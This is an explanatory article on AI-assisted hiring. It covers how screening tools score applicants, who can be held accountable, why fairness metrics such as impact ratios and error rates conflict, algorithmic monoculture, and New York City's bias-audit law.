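# Algorithmic accountability and candidate rights in AI-assisted recruitment: transparency duties and the limits of fairness metrics

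## How software influences hiring and who can be held to account

Employers that receive more applications than their staff can read often use software to sort them. A screening tool is software that scores, ranks, filters or recommends job applicants, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Some tools check one fact, such as the right to work in a country. Others grade a whole résumé, or conduct an interview and write a report on it. Algorithmic accountability in recruitment means the duties and remedies that apply to these tools. It covers what employers and software companies must disclose, what a rejected applicant can demand from them, and who is liable when a tool unlawfully excludes someone.

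Estimates of how many employers use these tools vary with the survey and its questions. For *The State of AI in HR 2026*, SHRM, the American association of human-resources (HR) professionals, surveyed HR staff in December 2025. Of those surveyed, 27% reported AI in recruiting and 39% reported it somewhere in their HR department, rising to 60% among organisations with at least 5,000 employees. "Recruiting" here includes scheduling interviews and placing advertisements, so the share that scores applicants is probably lower. The data are unweighted, and SHRM gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, a March 2026 poll of 1,000 US HR employees, put the use of AI in hiring decisions at 73%. SHRM's figure is more useful because it separates recruiting from other HR work. But it counts employers, and large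 employers attract far more applicants than small ones, so jobseekers probably encounter screening tools more often than 27% suggests.

### One application, from advertisement to offer

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, talked to more than 30 employers about automated hiring between March 2025 and January 2026, and published what it learned in *Recruitment rewired* (2026). Its *Key findings* chapter describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate posts. Suppose a young woman is looking for a job at such a company. Each tool she encounters below is in use somewhere, though few employers use them all.

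The first selection happens before a candidate applies. When a company buys a job advertisement on a social network, it describes the audience it wants, and the network's delivery algorithm picks which of those users see it. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a study of skewed advertising, cites earlier research on advertisements for science and engineering jobs that advertisers meant to be gender-neutral but that reached more men, because women cost more to reach. In October 2025 the French rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, ruled that Facebook's system treats users differently by gender and so discriminates indirectly by sex. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The recruiter sees only the applications that arrive, and a woman who never saw the advertisement has no rejection to contest.

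The application form opens with yes-or-no questions about whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK and holds the required qualification. Recruiters call these knockout or "kill" questions. The output is a pass or a fail, and a fail ends the application without anyone reading it.

Next, a parser extracts the résumé's text and sorts it into fields such as employers, dates, degrees and skills, which the recruiter sees as a profile. Workday, a large US supplier of HR software, extracts the applicant's skills from the résumé and application form, and the job's skills from the posting. If a parser misreads a date or misses a skill that the applicant described in unusual words, the error affects every score that depends on that field.

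When most people talk about AI in hiring, they have the match score in mind. Workday's skills match compares a candidate's skills with the job's, giving more weight to those the employer marked as required. It rates the match Strong, Good, Fair or Low, or returns Pending or Unable to Score. Workday's HiredScore product gives a letter grade instead. Workday's *Concept: HiredScore Grades* (2023) explains that an A means the candidate meets or exceeds the basic requirements, that a D means the candidate does not meet them, and that a recruiter with a long list can put the highest grades at the top.

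Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, describe a computation typical of modern matching systems in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. A model turns the résumé and the job description into two long lists of numbers, r and j, and the system computes the cosine of the angle between them, r·j / (|r||j|). The closer the result is to 1, the more alike the two texts are by the model's measure. The system then sorts all applicants by this number and keeps the top K.

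A top-K cutoff affects what an applicant can learn about her rejection. If K is 500, the applicant ranked 501st is rejected, however good her score. Other employers set a fixed threshold instead. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) gives the public an example in which the system may reject an application that scores below a certain level before a recruiter can look at it. An applicant rejected under a threshold can tell where she fell short from her score and the pass mark, but under a top-K cutoff she would also need to know how everyone else scored.

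The applicant may then have to play a behavioural game, fill in a personality test or answer an automated interviewer. The ICO found employers using tools that score interview transcripts, and tools that analyse the language, tone and content of speech on video to predict personality. It found none using biometric data to detect emotions. The recruiter usually receives a score or a written report. In the hiring process that *Better Together* (2025) describes, recruiters shortlisted applicants using application materials and a keyword-based résumé score. The researchers ran an experiment that randomly varied whether recruiters also saw a report on the applicant's AI interview.

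At the shortlist stage, a person usually enters the decision. Employers told the ICO that hiring managers review the scores on a dashboard and choose manually who goes forward. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* contains a case study in which the dashboard marks each candidate red, amber or green and also holds the candidate's answers. The manager was trained to review all of the scores, but in practice reads the greens and some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those red rejections as decisions by the software alone, even though the manager entered them. Green and red candidates in the same process can therefore get quite different amounts of human judgement. Sometimes candidates are passed over without being rejected. At the recruitment firm in *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025), a matching tool ranks the people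 in the firm's database and the recruiter contacts those near the top. The people further down may never learn that there was a vacancy.

The offer is mostly a human decision, made by a hiring manager who interviews the finalists. But the manager can choose only from candidates who passed the earlier stages, and the ICO saw most automation in those stages, before any recruiter had spoken to a candidate.

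### Rules, learned scores and language models

These tools differ in who wrote the criterion, which affects who can explain a rejection. A knockout question is a fixed rule chosen by someone at the employer. Everyone who gives the same answer gets the same result, and the employer can explain the outcome in one sentence. The ICO does not count such a filter as a "decision" under UK data protection law, because the software enforces a static rule without evaluating the person.

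A score learned from past hiring decisions can reflect preferences that nobody chose to build in. *How Candidate Grades Are Determined*, a help page from the HR software supplier Dayforce, describes a grading system that compares a candidate's experience with that of past candidates. The system also adjusts its scoring to the employer's own record of whom it moved forward or declined, and why. If the employer's recruiters used to pass over people with career breaks, the score can reflect that habit. Employers cannot modify the factors. Dayforce presents this as a safeguard that keeps grading consistent and reduces bias, but it also means that an employer who suspects a problem with one factor cannot switch it off. Not every product works this way. The ICO found fit scores based on weights that recruiters had set themselves for traits such as being adaptable or resourceful.

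The newest hiring tools use language models. In August 2026 Workday replaced the basic matching and grading in part of HiredScore with a large language model, which checks each qualification separately against the parsed résumé. The recruiter gets a plain-language explanation for each match and a "Fit & Gap" view of the candidate. The explanation is much easier to understand than a cosine similarity score, and an applicant who obtained it could challenge it. However, a language model can give a plausible reason that had little effect on the grade, and even an accurate reason doesn't establish whether the job needs the qualification.

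### What each party knows

The vendor, the company that builds or supplies a screening tool, knows how the tool computes a score and what data went into it, but often cannot see how it performs on a particular employer's applicants. The deployer, the employer or agency that uses the tool, picked the product, set the cutoffs and knows whom it hired, but tends not to know how the tool works internally. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reports that employers often receive high-level summaries instead of detailed documentation, although they bear the legal liability. At Barcelona's public employment agency, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), the agency could not see the platform's matching logic, and nobody documented which keywords its analysts searched for. Deployers may not know the law either.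 In SHRM's survey, 57% of HR professionals in US states that regulate AI in employment were unaware of the rules.

Outside auditors test tools for bias, but they can test only what the vendor or deployer gives them. Regulators have enforcement powers, but they struggle with the technology and with companies that operate across jurisdictions. Even the ICO's findings come from employers who volunteered to talk, not from an audit or investigation, so they may well make the industry look better than it is.

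Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that a hiring system can discriminate even when none of its components does so alone. A résumé parser may show no bias by itself and still contribute to a biased result once an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and cutoff. They also argue that no single party could audit the combined system, even if everyone cooperated. This claim, which they base on a review of literature and regulation, seems too strong. An employer that records who applied, who advanced and which groups they belong to can detect a gap between groups without inspecting the vendor's code. Their argument does hold for tracing the gap to one component, which is harder. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) adds that the phrase "human in the loop" leaves responsibility unassigned. It recommends recording, for every stage, who can change a score or filter, who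 approves an action, and how a candidate can contest the data.

The applicant knows some things that nobody else does, such as whether the parsed résumé is right or whether a disability slowed her down in a timed game, but she knows little about the process itself. She can see that software is involved if she plays a game or talks to a chatbot, but usually not if she uploads a résumé. Either way, she does not normally learn her score or how others fared. Most of the privacy notices that the ICO reviewed were too vague to help; many offered only general remarks about the tools or a reference to another company's privacy policy. Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment*, which the ICO commissioned, found that job seekers in its focus groups generally had a limited understanding of how automated decisions work. Knowing which software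 the employer uses would not tell an applicant exactly how her application was handled, because two applicants for the same job can go through different processes. Dayforce's *View Candidate Grades* (2025), for example, notes that the system hides grades for candidates who live in New York City because of the city's legal requirements.

### Discrimination, and five ways to answer for it

Intentional discrimination means treating an applicant worse because of a characteristic such as sex, race, age or disability. A filter that rejects everyone over 55 is a clear example. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group (people who share one of those characteristics) without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended it. Manasturean's *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* traces the American doctrine to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme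 Court decided in 1971. The company required a high-school diploma and test scores for moves to better positions. These requirements kept most Black employees out of those positions, though the company had not introduced them in order to discriminate. The diploma requirement was what would now be called a knockout question, so even a tool that learns nothing from data can have a disparate impact. European lawyers call disparate impact indirect discrimination, the term used in the French ruling on Facebook.

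Lawmakers, regulators and courts have five main ways to hold someone accountable for a screening tool. Pre-use notice informs an applicant before the employer uses the tool on her, while she can still ask questions or ask to be assessed another way. A published audit makes public the results of a bias audit, which is a documented test using one or more fairness metrics, numbers that compare a tool's outcomes or errors between groups. Explanation and correction follow an adverse decision, meaning a rejection or other unfavourable outcome, and allow the applicant to learn what counted against her and have false data corrected. Human review is reconsideration by a person with the authority and information to change the result, which the manager glancing at red candidates did not provide. Liability allows a court or regulator to make the vendor or the deployer pay compensation or a penalty, or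 change the practice.

These disclosures differ in who receives the information, and one kind cannot replace another. If a published audit reports that women pass a tool's cutoff at 90% of the rate for men, a rejected woman still cannot tell whether her sex counted against her. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, measured this problem using census records in place of job applications and counting a high income as a pass. Barach re-scored each record with sex, race and age set to the values of the advantaged group, and counted a person as harmed if a rejection then turned into a pass. When reviewers may reopen only 5% of decisions and choose them by group membership, they find 6% of the harmed people, so group membership gives them almost no help in finding the wrong decisions. When they choose by the individual change in score, they find 55%,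 though this overstates how well the method works because the same re-scoring both defines the harm and detects it.

An explanation given to one applicant can be accurate without showing how a requirement affects her group. She may be told, correctly, that she lacks a required certificate, even though the requirement excludes most people in her group and has little to do with the job. Only a comparison across many applicants can reveal that, and she does not have their files. A regulator with the power to demand them can examine both individual decisions and patterns across applicants. It can also examine records too private to publish and code that the vendor treats as a trade secret.

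Every law, lawsuit and experiment in this field raises two questions. What is an applicant entitled to know, correct and have reconsidered when software helps decide on her application? And what does passing a fairness test establish about a screening tool?

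## One applicant pool judged by four fairness metrics

An auditor can compare a screening tool's treatment of two groups in several ways, and a tool that passes one comparison may fail another on the same applicants. Often the cause is arithmetic rather than a fault in the tool. A small invented pool of applicants shows how the comparisons conflict.

Suppose that 200 people apply for a job. Group A has 100 applicants, 60 of them qualified. Group B also has 100, but only 30 of them are qualified. These shares, 0.60 and 0.30, are the groups' base rates. Assume for now that somebody knows for certain who is qualified, although in practice nobody does. The tool selects some applicants and rejects the rest, and the auditor calculates four quantities:

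- Impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group with the highest rate
- True-positive rate (TPR) = qualified applicants selected ÷ all qualified applicants
- False-positive rate (FPR) = unqualified applicants selected ÷ all unqualified applicants
- Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV) = qualified applicants selected ÷ all applicants selected

The impact ratio already compares the groups. The auditor calculates the other three metrics for each group and checks whether they match. If the true-positive rates match, qualified applicants from either group have the same chance of passing. If the false-positive rates match, the same is true of unqualified applicants. Precision matters most to the recruiter, because if it matches, applicants who pass are equally likely to be qualified in either group.

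Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.80 is a sign of adverse impact. The rule comes from US federal guidelines of 1978. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal regulator for job discrimination, was close to withdrawing those guidelines in October 2026. The calculation is simple and rather crude. If a tool passes 98% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.82 and the tool satisfies the rule, although it rejects the second group ten times as often as the first.

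### Sixty and thirty, or forty-five each

A perfect predictor selects the 60 qualified people in group A and the 30 in group B. It makes no errors, so the true-positive rate and the precision are 1 in both groups and the false-positive rate is 0. The impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50, below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80.

So the rule flags a tool that has made no mistakes. A low ratio is a reason to investigate, not a finding of guilt, and the employer can answer it by showing the tool's validity, which is how well the score measures or predicts what the job requires. But the example shows that an impact ratio alone is not enough to tell an accurate tool from a prejudiced one.

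Now suppose the employer wants a ratio of 1.0 and fills the same 90 places with the best 45 applicants from each group. In group A, all 45 are qualified, but the employer rejects 15 other qualified applicants. In group B, the employer takes all 30 qualified applicants and 15 unqualified ones. The true-positive rate is now 0.75 in A and 1.00 in B, and precision is 1.00 in A and 0.67 in B. The employer also has to use a different cutoff for each group, which means treating applicants differently because of their group.

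The table adds two less extreme tools, both of which make mistakes in both groups.

| Who gets selected | Selected (A, B) | Impact ratio | TPR (A, B) | FPR (A, B) | Precision (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the qualified applicants | 60, 30 | 0.50 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0, 0 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| The best 45 from each group | 45, 45 | 1.00 | 0.75, 1.00 | 0, 0.21 | 1.00, 0.67 |
| Equal precision and equal TPR | 64, 32 | 0.50 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.40, 0.11 | 0.75, 0.75 |
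| Equal TPR and equal FPR | 56, 38 | 0.68 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.86, 0.63 |

### Why the error rates and precision conflict

A better designer could not have rescued the two imperfect tools. To see why, take a group of N applicants with base rate p. The number of qualified people selected is TPR × p × N. Dividing by precision gives everyone selected, and subtracting the qualified leaves the unqualified people selected: TPR × p × N × (1 − PPV) / PPV. The group has (1 − p) × N unqualified members, so the false-positive rate is

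FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this equation to show that the metrics conflict. If two groups have the same precision and the same true-positive rate, only p/(1 − p), the odds that a group member is qualified, differs on the right-hand side. Those odds are 60/40 = 1.5 in group A and 30/70 = 0.43 in group B. With precision at 0.75 and the true-positive rate at 0.80, the false-positive rate is 1.5 × 1/3 × 0.80 = 0.40 in A and about 0.11 in B. An unqualified applicant from A is therefore three and a half times as likely to get through as one from B.

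A group's selection rate is p × TPR / PPV, so if precision and the true-positive rate are equal across groups, the impact ratio equals the ratio of the base rates, here 0.50. No tool that meets both conditions can satisfy the four-fifths rule on this pool.

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a score used in criminal courts and meant to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both statements could be true. Because 51% of the Black defendants in the data had reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants, a label that was equally accurate for both groups had to produce some imbalance in error rates. A vendor of hiring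 software could likewise be right to advertise equal precision while rejected applicants are right to complain of unequal error rates. A false positive from COMPAS can lead to a defendant's imprisonment, whereas in hiring it gets someone an interview. The mistake that hurts a job applicant most directly is a false negative, the rejection of a qualified person.

A related proof covers tools that give scores without any cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, start from calibration: among applicants with a score of 0.7, 70% should be qualified, in group A and in group B alike. They add two conditions, that qualified applicants have the same average score in both groups (call it x) and that unqualified applicants do too (call it y). Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, which for the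 example pool gives

0.60 = 0.60x + 0.40y

0.30 = 0.30x + 0.70y

The equation for group A gives y = 1.5(1 − x), and the equation for group B gives y = 0.43(1 − x). Both can hold only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means the tool predicts perfectly.

The other exception is equal base rates, which make the two equations identical. Even a tool that gives every applicant the same score then meets all three conditions, so meeting them doesn't show that the tool is useful. Requiring only approximate equality doesn't help much. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to perfect or the groups' base rates are close to equal. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so a panel of human recruiters faces the same limits.

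A pass-or-fail cutoff allows a slightly wider exception, because the false-positive rate is zero whenever precision is 1. A tool that selected 80% of the qualified people in each group and nobody else would give both groups the same three rates. But 12 of the 52 people it rejected in group A would be qualified, against 6 of the 76 in group B, so a rejected person would be more likely to be qualified in group A.

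### Is the gap larger than chance?

Real applicant pools are samples, and two groups will rarely pass at exactly the same rate even if the tool treats them alike. Auditors therefore often test for statistical significance. With selection rates s_A and s_B, group sizes n_A and n_B, and s for the selection rate of both groups together, the usual test statistic is

z = (s_A − s_B) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

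A value of 1.96 or more is significant at the 5% level, which means that if the tool treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap that large in either direction less than 5% of the time.

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 38 of 100 from another. The impact ratio is 0.76, below the four-fifths threshold, but the z-score is only 1.71, so chance remains a reasonable explanation. If a larger employer's tool selects 5,000 of 10,000 applicants from one group and 4,500 of 10,000 from the other, the ratio is 0.90, well above the threshold, but the z-score is 7.08, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

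Auditors who flag an employer only when the ratio is below 0.80 and the difference is significant would clear both employers, though it isn't clear that they should. The small employer's 200 applicants are too few to show whether the tool is even-handed. With 75 of 150 selected from one group and 57 of 150 from the other, the same selection rates give a z of 2.09. At the large employer, the gap satisfies the four-fifths rule but still means that 500 fewer people were selected from one group than from the other. Auditors can use a significance test to judge whether a gap is real, but they judge whether it is big enough to matter by a convention, the 0.80 threshold.

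### What only a metric can reveal

Although these metrics conflict, they are worth calculating because they expose patterns that no single decision shows. One example is pymetrics, a vendor that assesses job applicants with online games measuring traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the vendor's records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The games do not overtly contain demographic information, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model it built.

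Across all positions together, the tools recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers also examined each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically significant. About 18% of the positions they could test showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Testing hundreds of positions at the 5% level produces some false positives, and correcting for this reduced the share to 10.6%. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions. These figures cover only the roughly 40% of applicants who reported their race, but they show adverse impact that an employer reading only the pooled figures would have missed. Pooling the successive stages of one hiring process can hide a gap in much the same way.

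An employer can also use metrics to compare tools before buying one, if it tries them on the same applicants. The last tool in the table has an impact ratio of 0.68 on the example pool. With the same true-positive and false-positive rates, its ratio would be 1.0 at an employer whose applicant groups had equal base rates. An employer can therefore learn little about the ratio it will get from one that a vendor measured on another client's applicants.

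The employer should not rely on a single metric either. Yashwant and colleagues, whose similarity-based matching system was discussed earlier, applied nine metrics to artificial résumés, changing details such as age or place of residence while keeping qualifications fixed. Score changes, the share of candidates who stayed on the shortlist, and the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates were all within tolerance. The measures of how far candidates moved in the ranking and of the ranking's overall quality both produced borderline warnings. One warning concerned the neutral résumés, which carried no demographic signal, so some of the warnings that a large set of metrics produces may have nothing to do with bias.

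### Who decides that an applicant is qualified?

So far we have assumed that every applicant in the pool is correctly labelled as qualified or unqualified. Real employers have only substitutes for these labels, such as past hiring decisions, managers' ratings, or resemblance to people already in the job. Pymetrics, for example, trained a model by comparing the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role with random profiles from its database. In such a model, "qualified" roughly means playing the games the way current employees do.

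Suppose that 45 people in group B can do the job, but that past managers underrated such applicants, so the employer's data label only 30 of them as qualified. A tool that reproduces the labels exactly would have a true-positive rate of 1, a false-positive rate of 0 and a precision of 1 in both groups when measured against those labels. But it would identify only 30 of the 45 people in group B who can do the job, so its actual true-positive rate in that group would be 0.67. The audit would miss this error because it uses the same prejudiced labels that the tool learned from.

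The great advantage of the impact ratio is that it needs no label. Here it would be 0.50, which would flag a possible problem. But it was also 0.50 for the perfect predictor, when the 30 labels were correct. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence about the job and how the labels were produced, which the selection figures don't provide.

Some of these metrics are also hard to measure in practice, because an employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them. It can roughly estimate precision from those hires, but the true-positive and false-positive rates depend on how many rejected applicants were qualified, and the employer never sees them work. Researchers get round this by inventing candidates whose relative merits they know. Castleman, Shen and Metevier (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, constructed pairs of résumés for particular jobs in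 this way. Many of the language models they tested could not consistently pick the better candidate, and when the two were equally qualified, the models did not reliably decline to choose. This is useful evidence about the models, but an employer has no such known answers for its real applicants.

### Ten employers with one score

All of these metrics describe one tool at a time, but an applicant usually applies to more than one employer. If ten employers each reject half of group A and half of group B, each has an impact ratio of 1.0. If their screens are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If all ten buy the same score and use the same cutoff, the chance is 1 in 2. An audit of any single employer would give the same result in both cases.

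Researchers call the shared version algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. It can happen even when employers use different products, because different language models tend to make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate résumés for real job descriptions and simulated firms that each interview the top quarter. With 20 firms, each using a model picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had decided independently, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of the 20% were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible recruiter would have rejected.

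That qualification matters even more for the newer experiment in *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), which gave ten openly available models a vacancy and two artificial candidate profiles and asked which candidate to call for interview. The experiment compared each finished model with its base version, the text predictor that exists before the developer trains it to follow instructions. At least nine of the ten finished models rejected the same candidate in 17.3% of cases, compared with 5.6% for the base versions and about 1% if all ten chose at random. *Monocultural Biases* attributes most of the increase to the finished models' closer attention to skills and experience, which is what an employer wants. The difference between groups is harder to excuse, with rejection by at least nine models ranging from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of race, sex and age.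 Age accounted for most of the spread, with rates of 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones with the same qualifications.

Evidence from real applicants is scarcer. In the pymetrics data, 10% of the people who applied to four positions got no recommendation from any of them. If every position had rejected applicants independently at the average rate of about 42%, the figure would have been roughly 3%. Among those who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, though this group had only 522 people. Rejections were correlated because the vendor kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for each new application. In addition, 42 of its models served more than one employer, so an applicant to two companies could receive the same score twice.

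Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies and found repeated rejections about as common as independent decisions would produce. The contrast is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their résumés to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and able recruiters at ten separate companies would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. Without a measure of applicant quality, Bommasani and colleagues cannot attribute all the excess rejections to the shared vendor. Their simulation of 939 applicants and 495 pymetrics models is also a little reassuring, since at least 52 models recommended each applicant. In a more realistic version, where people applied only to related positions, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere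 below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, dispute that monoculture shuts more people out, because employers have a fixed number of posts to fill. If two firms share a ranking of three candidates, one firm hires the top candidate and the other hires the runner-up. One person ends up without a job, just as with two different rankings. Likewise, if the ten employers have 20 posts between them and 200 applicants, 180 people will get no post whatever software the employers use. Kim and colleagues also simulated a market with a fixed number of posts. The applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when all firms shared a model, because the favoured candidates had several offers to choose from.

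This is a good answer to the claim that shared tools cause unemployment, but it is less convincing for an applicant whom a shared tool has misjudged. When employers use different screening tools, a mistake about her loses her one job and she can reasonably try elsewhere, but a shared tool repeats the mistake at every employer that uses it. In the market simulation, applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job if the firms' preferences were random, but only about twice as likely if they all used the same model. Hedden and Raghavan are right, however, that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when it comes from a single algorithm. In the pymetrics study, for example, one vendor's records covered 156 employers that no researcher could have audited one by one.

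### Choosing a metric

Someone who trusts the labels and thinks jobs should go to the people best able to do them will fill the 90 places with 60 people from group A and 30 from group B. Someone who suspects the labels underrate group B will want to move towards 45 from each group. So will someone who accepts the labels but thinks people who had worse schooling should not lose the jobs as well. Either of them then owes an explanation to the qualified people in group A, as many as 15, who would lose places.

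More data could resolve the disagreement over whether the labels are right, but not the disagreement over who should bear the burden of an unequal starting point. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend any one definition, and Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. She does, however, consider equal selection rates well suited to employment, where law or policy may call for them, but hard to justify for predictions of crime.

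Which metric matters most also depends on the stage of hiring. When interviewing a wrongly selected applicant takes up only half an hour, it seems reasonable to prioritize equal true-positive rates, so that qualified people from both groups are equally likely to get an interview. In the final choice of a pilot, precision matters much more. Even then, the employer has to decide how large a gap between the groups to tolerate, because no formula can determine this.

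Anyone who chooses the fairness metrics after the test can pick the ones that favour the tool. A vendor whose tool had the results in the table's third row could accurately advertise equal precision and equal true-positive rates, and leave out the impact ratio of 0.50 and the false-positive rates of 0.40 and 0.11. Naming the metrics and the acceptable gaps before the test prevents this, and also requires someone to defend the choice without knowing the result.

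## New York City's bias-audit law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (New York City Council, 2021) sets the metric for bias audits in advance but does not set an acceptable gap between groups. An employer that uses a covered screening tool must have an independent auditor calculate the tool's impact ratios every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city. The law took effect in January 2023, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

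### Which tools count

The statute applies to software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement. This is narrower than a natural reading of the statute, which would cover most of the match scores described earlier, since an A next to a candidate's name substantially assists the recruiter who sees it.

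Suppose a bank and a retailer buy the same résumé score. The bank gives the score 40% of an applicant's total and gives 30% each to a written test and a recruiter's rating, while the retailer weights the three equally. Only the bank needs an audit, because it gives the score more weight than any other factor, although a low score could lead either company to reject the same applicant. Few employers write down such exact weights. The rest have to judge whether a recruiter who sees the score first gives it more weight than anything else. The hiring manager in the ICO's case study, who glanced at the candidates marked red before rejecting them, was in effect relying on the colour alone, though his employer's written procedure would have given a different impression.

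The rule also limits the law to tools in which a computer at least partly identifies the inputs and how much each one matters. This excludes knockout questions and probably also scores whose weights a recruiter sets by hand. The department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), adds that the law does not apply when an employer searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply, because a candidate is someone who has already applied for a specific position. A recruiter who uses a matching tool to decide whom to contact therefore owes no audit or notice to the people the tool ranks lowest.

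The job must also be linked to the city, either because the employee works at an office there at least part of the time or because the job is remote and the employer associates it with a city office. Employment agencies located in the city must comply too.

### What an applicant can ask for

The notice must tell applicants that the employer will use such a tool and which job qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Only city residents have a right to the notice, so an employer need not notify someone who lives in New Jersey and applies for the same job.

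The notice must also explain how to request another selection process, or a reasonable accommodation under other laws, "if available". An applicant can ask for another process, but the department's final rule states that nothing in it requires an employer to provide one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to "opt out", which overstates what the applicant gets. An applicant with a disability may well have a right to an accommodation, but that right comes from disability law and would exist without Local Law 144.

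The employer must give notice at least ten business days before it uses the tool, but an applicant may not get that time to think, ask questions or request an accommodation. An employer may post one general notice on the employment section of its website, without mentioning any position. Under the FAQ, it can start using the tool ten business days later, regardless of when it advertises a particular job. If the notice went up last year, the tool can score a new applicant within minutes of her application. Employers that notify each applicant by email have to wait, so they have a good reason to use the website instead.

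An applicant can also ask in writing for the type of data the tool collects, its source and the employer's data retention policy, and the employer has 30 days to answer. The law does not give applicants a right to know their own score, the cutoff or the reason they were rejected.

An employer that breaks the law owes up to $500 for a first violation and for any others on the same day, and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day for 365 days), though they note that it is unclear whether violations accrue per system, per applicant or per job posting. But the statute treats a failure to notify a candidate as a separate violation, so an employer with thousands of applicants could perhaps owe far more. An applicant cannot sue under the statute over a missing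 audit or notice, but can still sue for discrimination under other laws.

### Working through the audit

For a tool that selects applicants or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by every combination of the two, known as intersectional categories. The final rule includes an example in which a vendor has collected data on 2,571 applicants from several employers. The table gives some of the results from this example.

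| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic women | 190 | 82 | 43.2% | 0.83 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

The intersectional figures are useful because an employer that compared only men with women would see a ratio of 0.98 and miss that Hispanic women pass at 83% of the rate for white men.

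The only ratio below 0.80 in the example is for the 17 Native American women. Selecting two more of them would have brought their selection rate level with that of white men. The significance test from the previous section gives a z-score of about 0.9 for this gap, so it could easily be due to chance. The ratio for Black applicants compared with white applicants is 0.84, which is above the threshold, but the z-score for that gap is 2.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Because the rule requires no significance test, a reader who looks only for ratios below 0.80 will overlook the gap between Black and white applicants and focus on the one that chance could easily explain.

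An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In this example the cutoff is 52 people, so the auditor could omit the ratio for the 17 women. The summary must still give the number of applicants in the group, their selection rate and the auditor's reason for the exclusion, so a reader can work out the ratio. A percentage is an odd choice of threshold, because the reliability of a selection rate depends on the number of people behind it. An auditor could omit the ratio for a group of 1,900 in a pool of 100,000, even though that is plenty of people for a good estimate, but would have to include the ratio for a group of four in a pool of 168.

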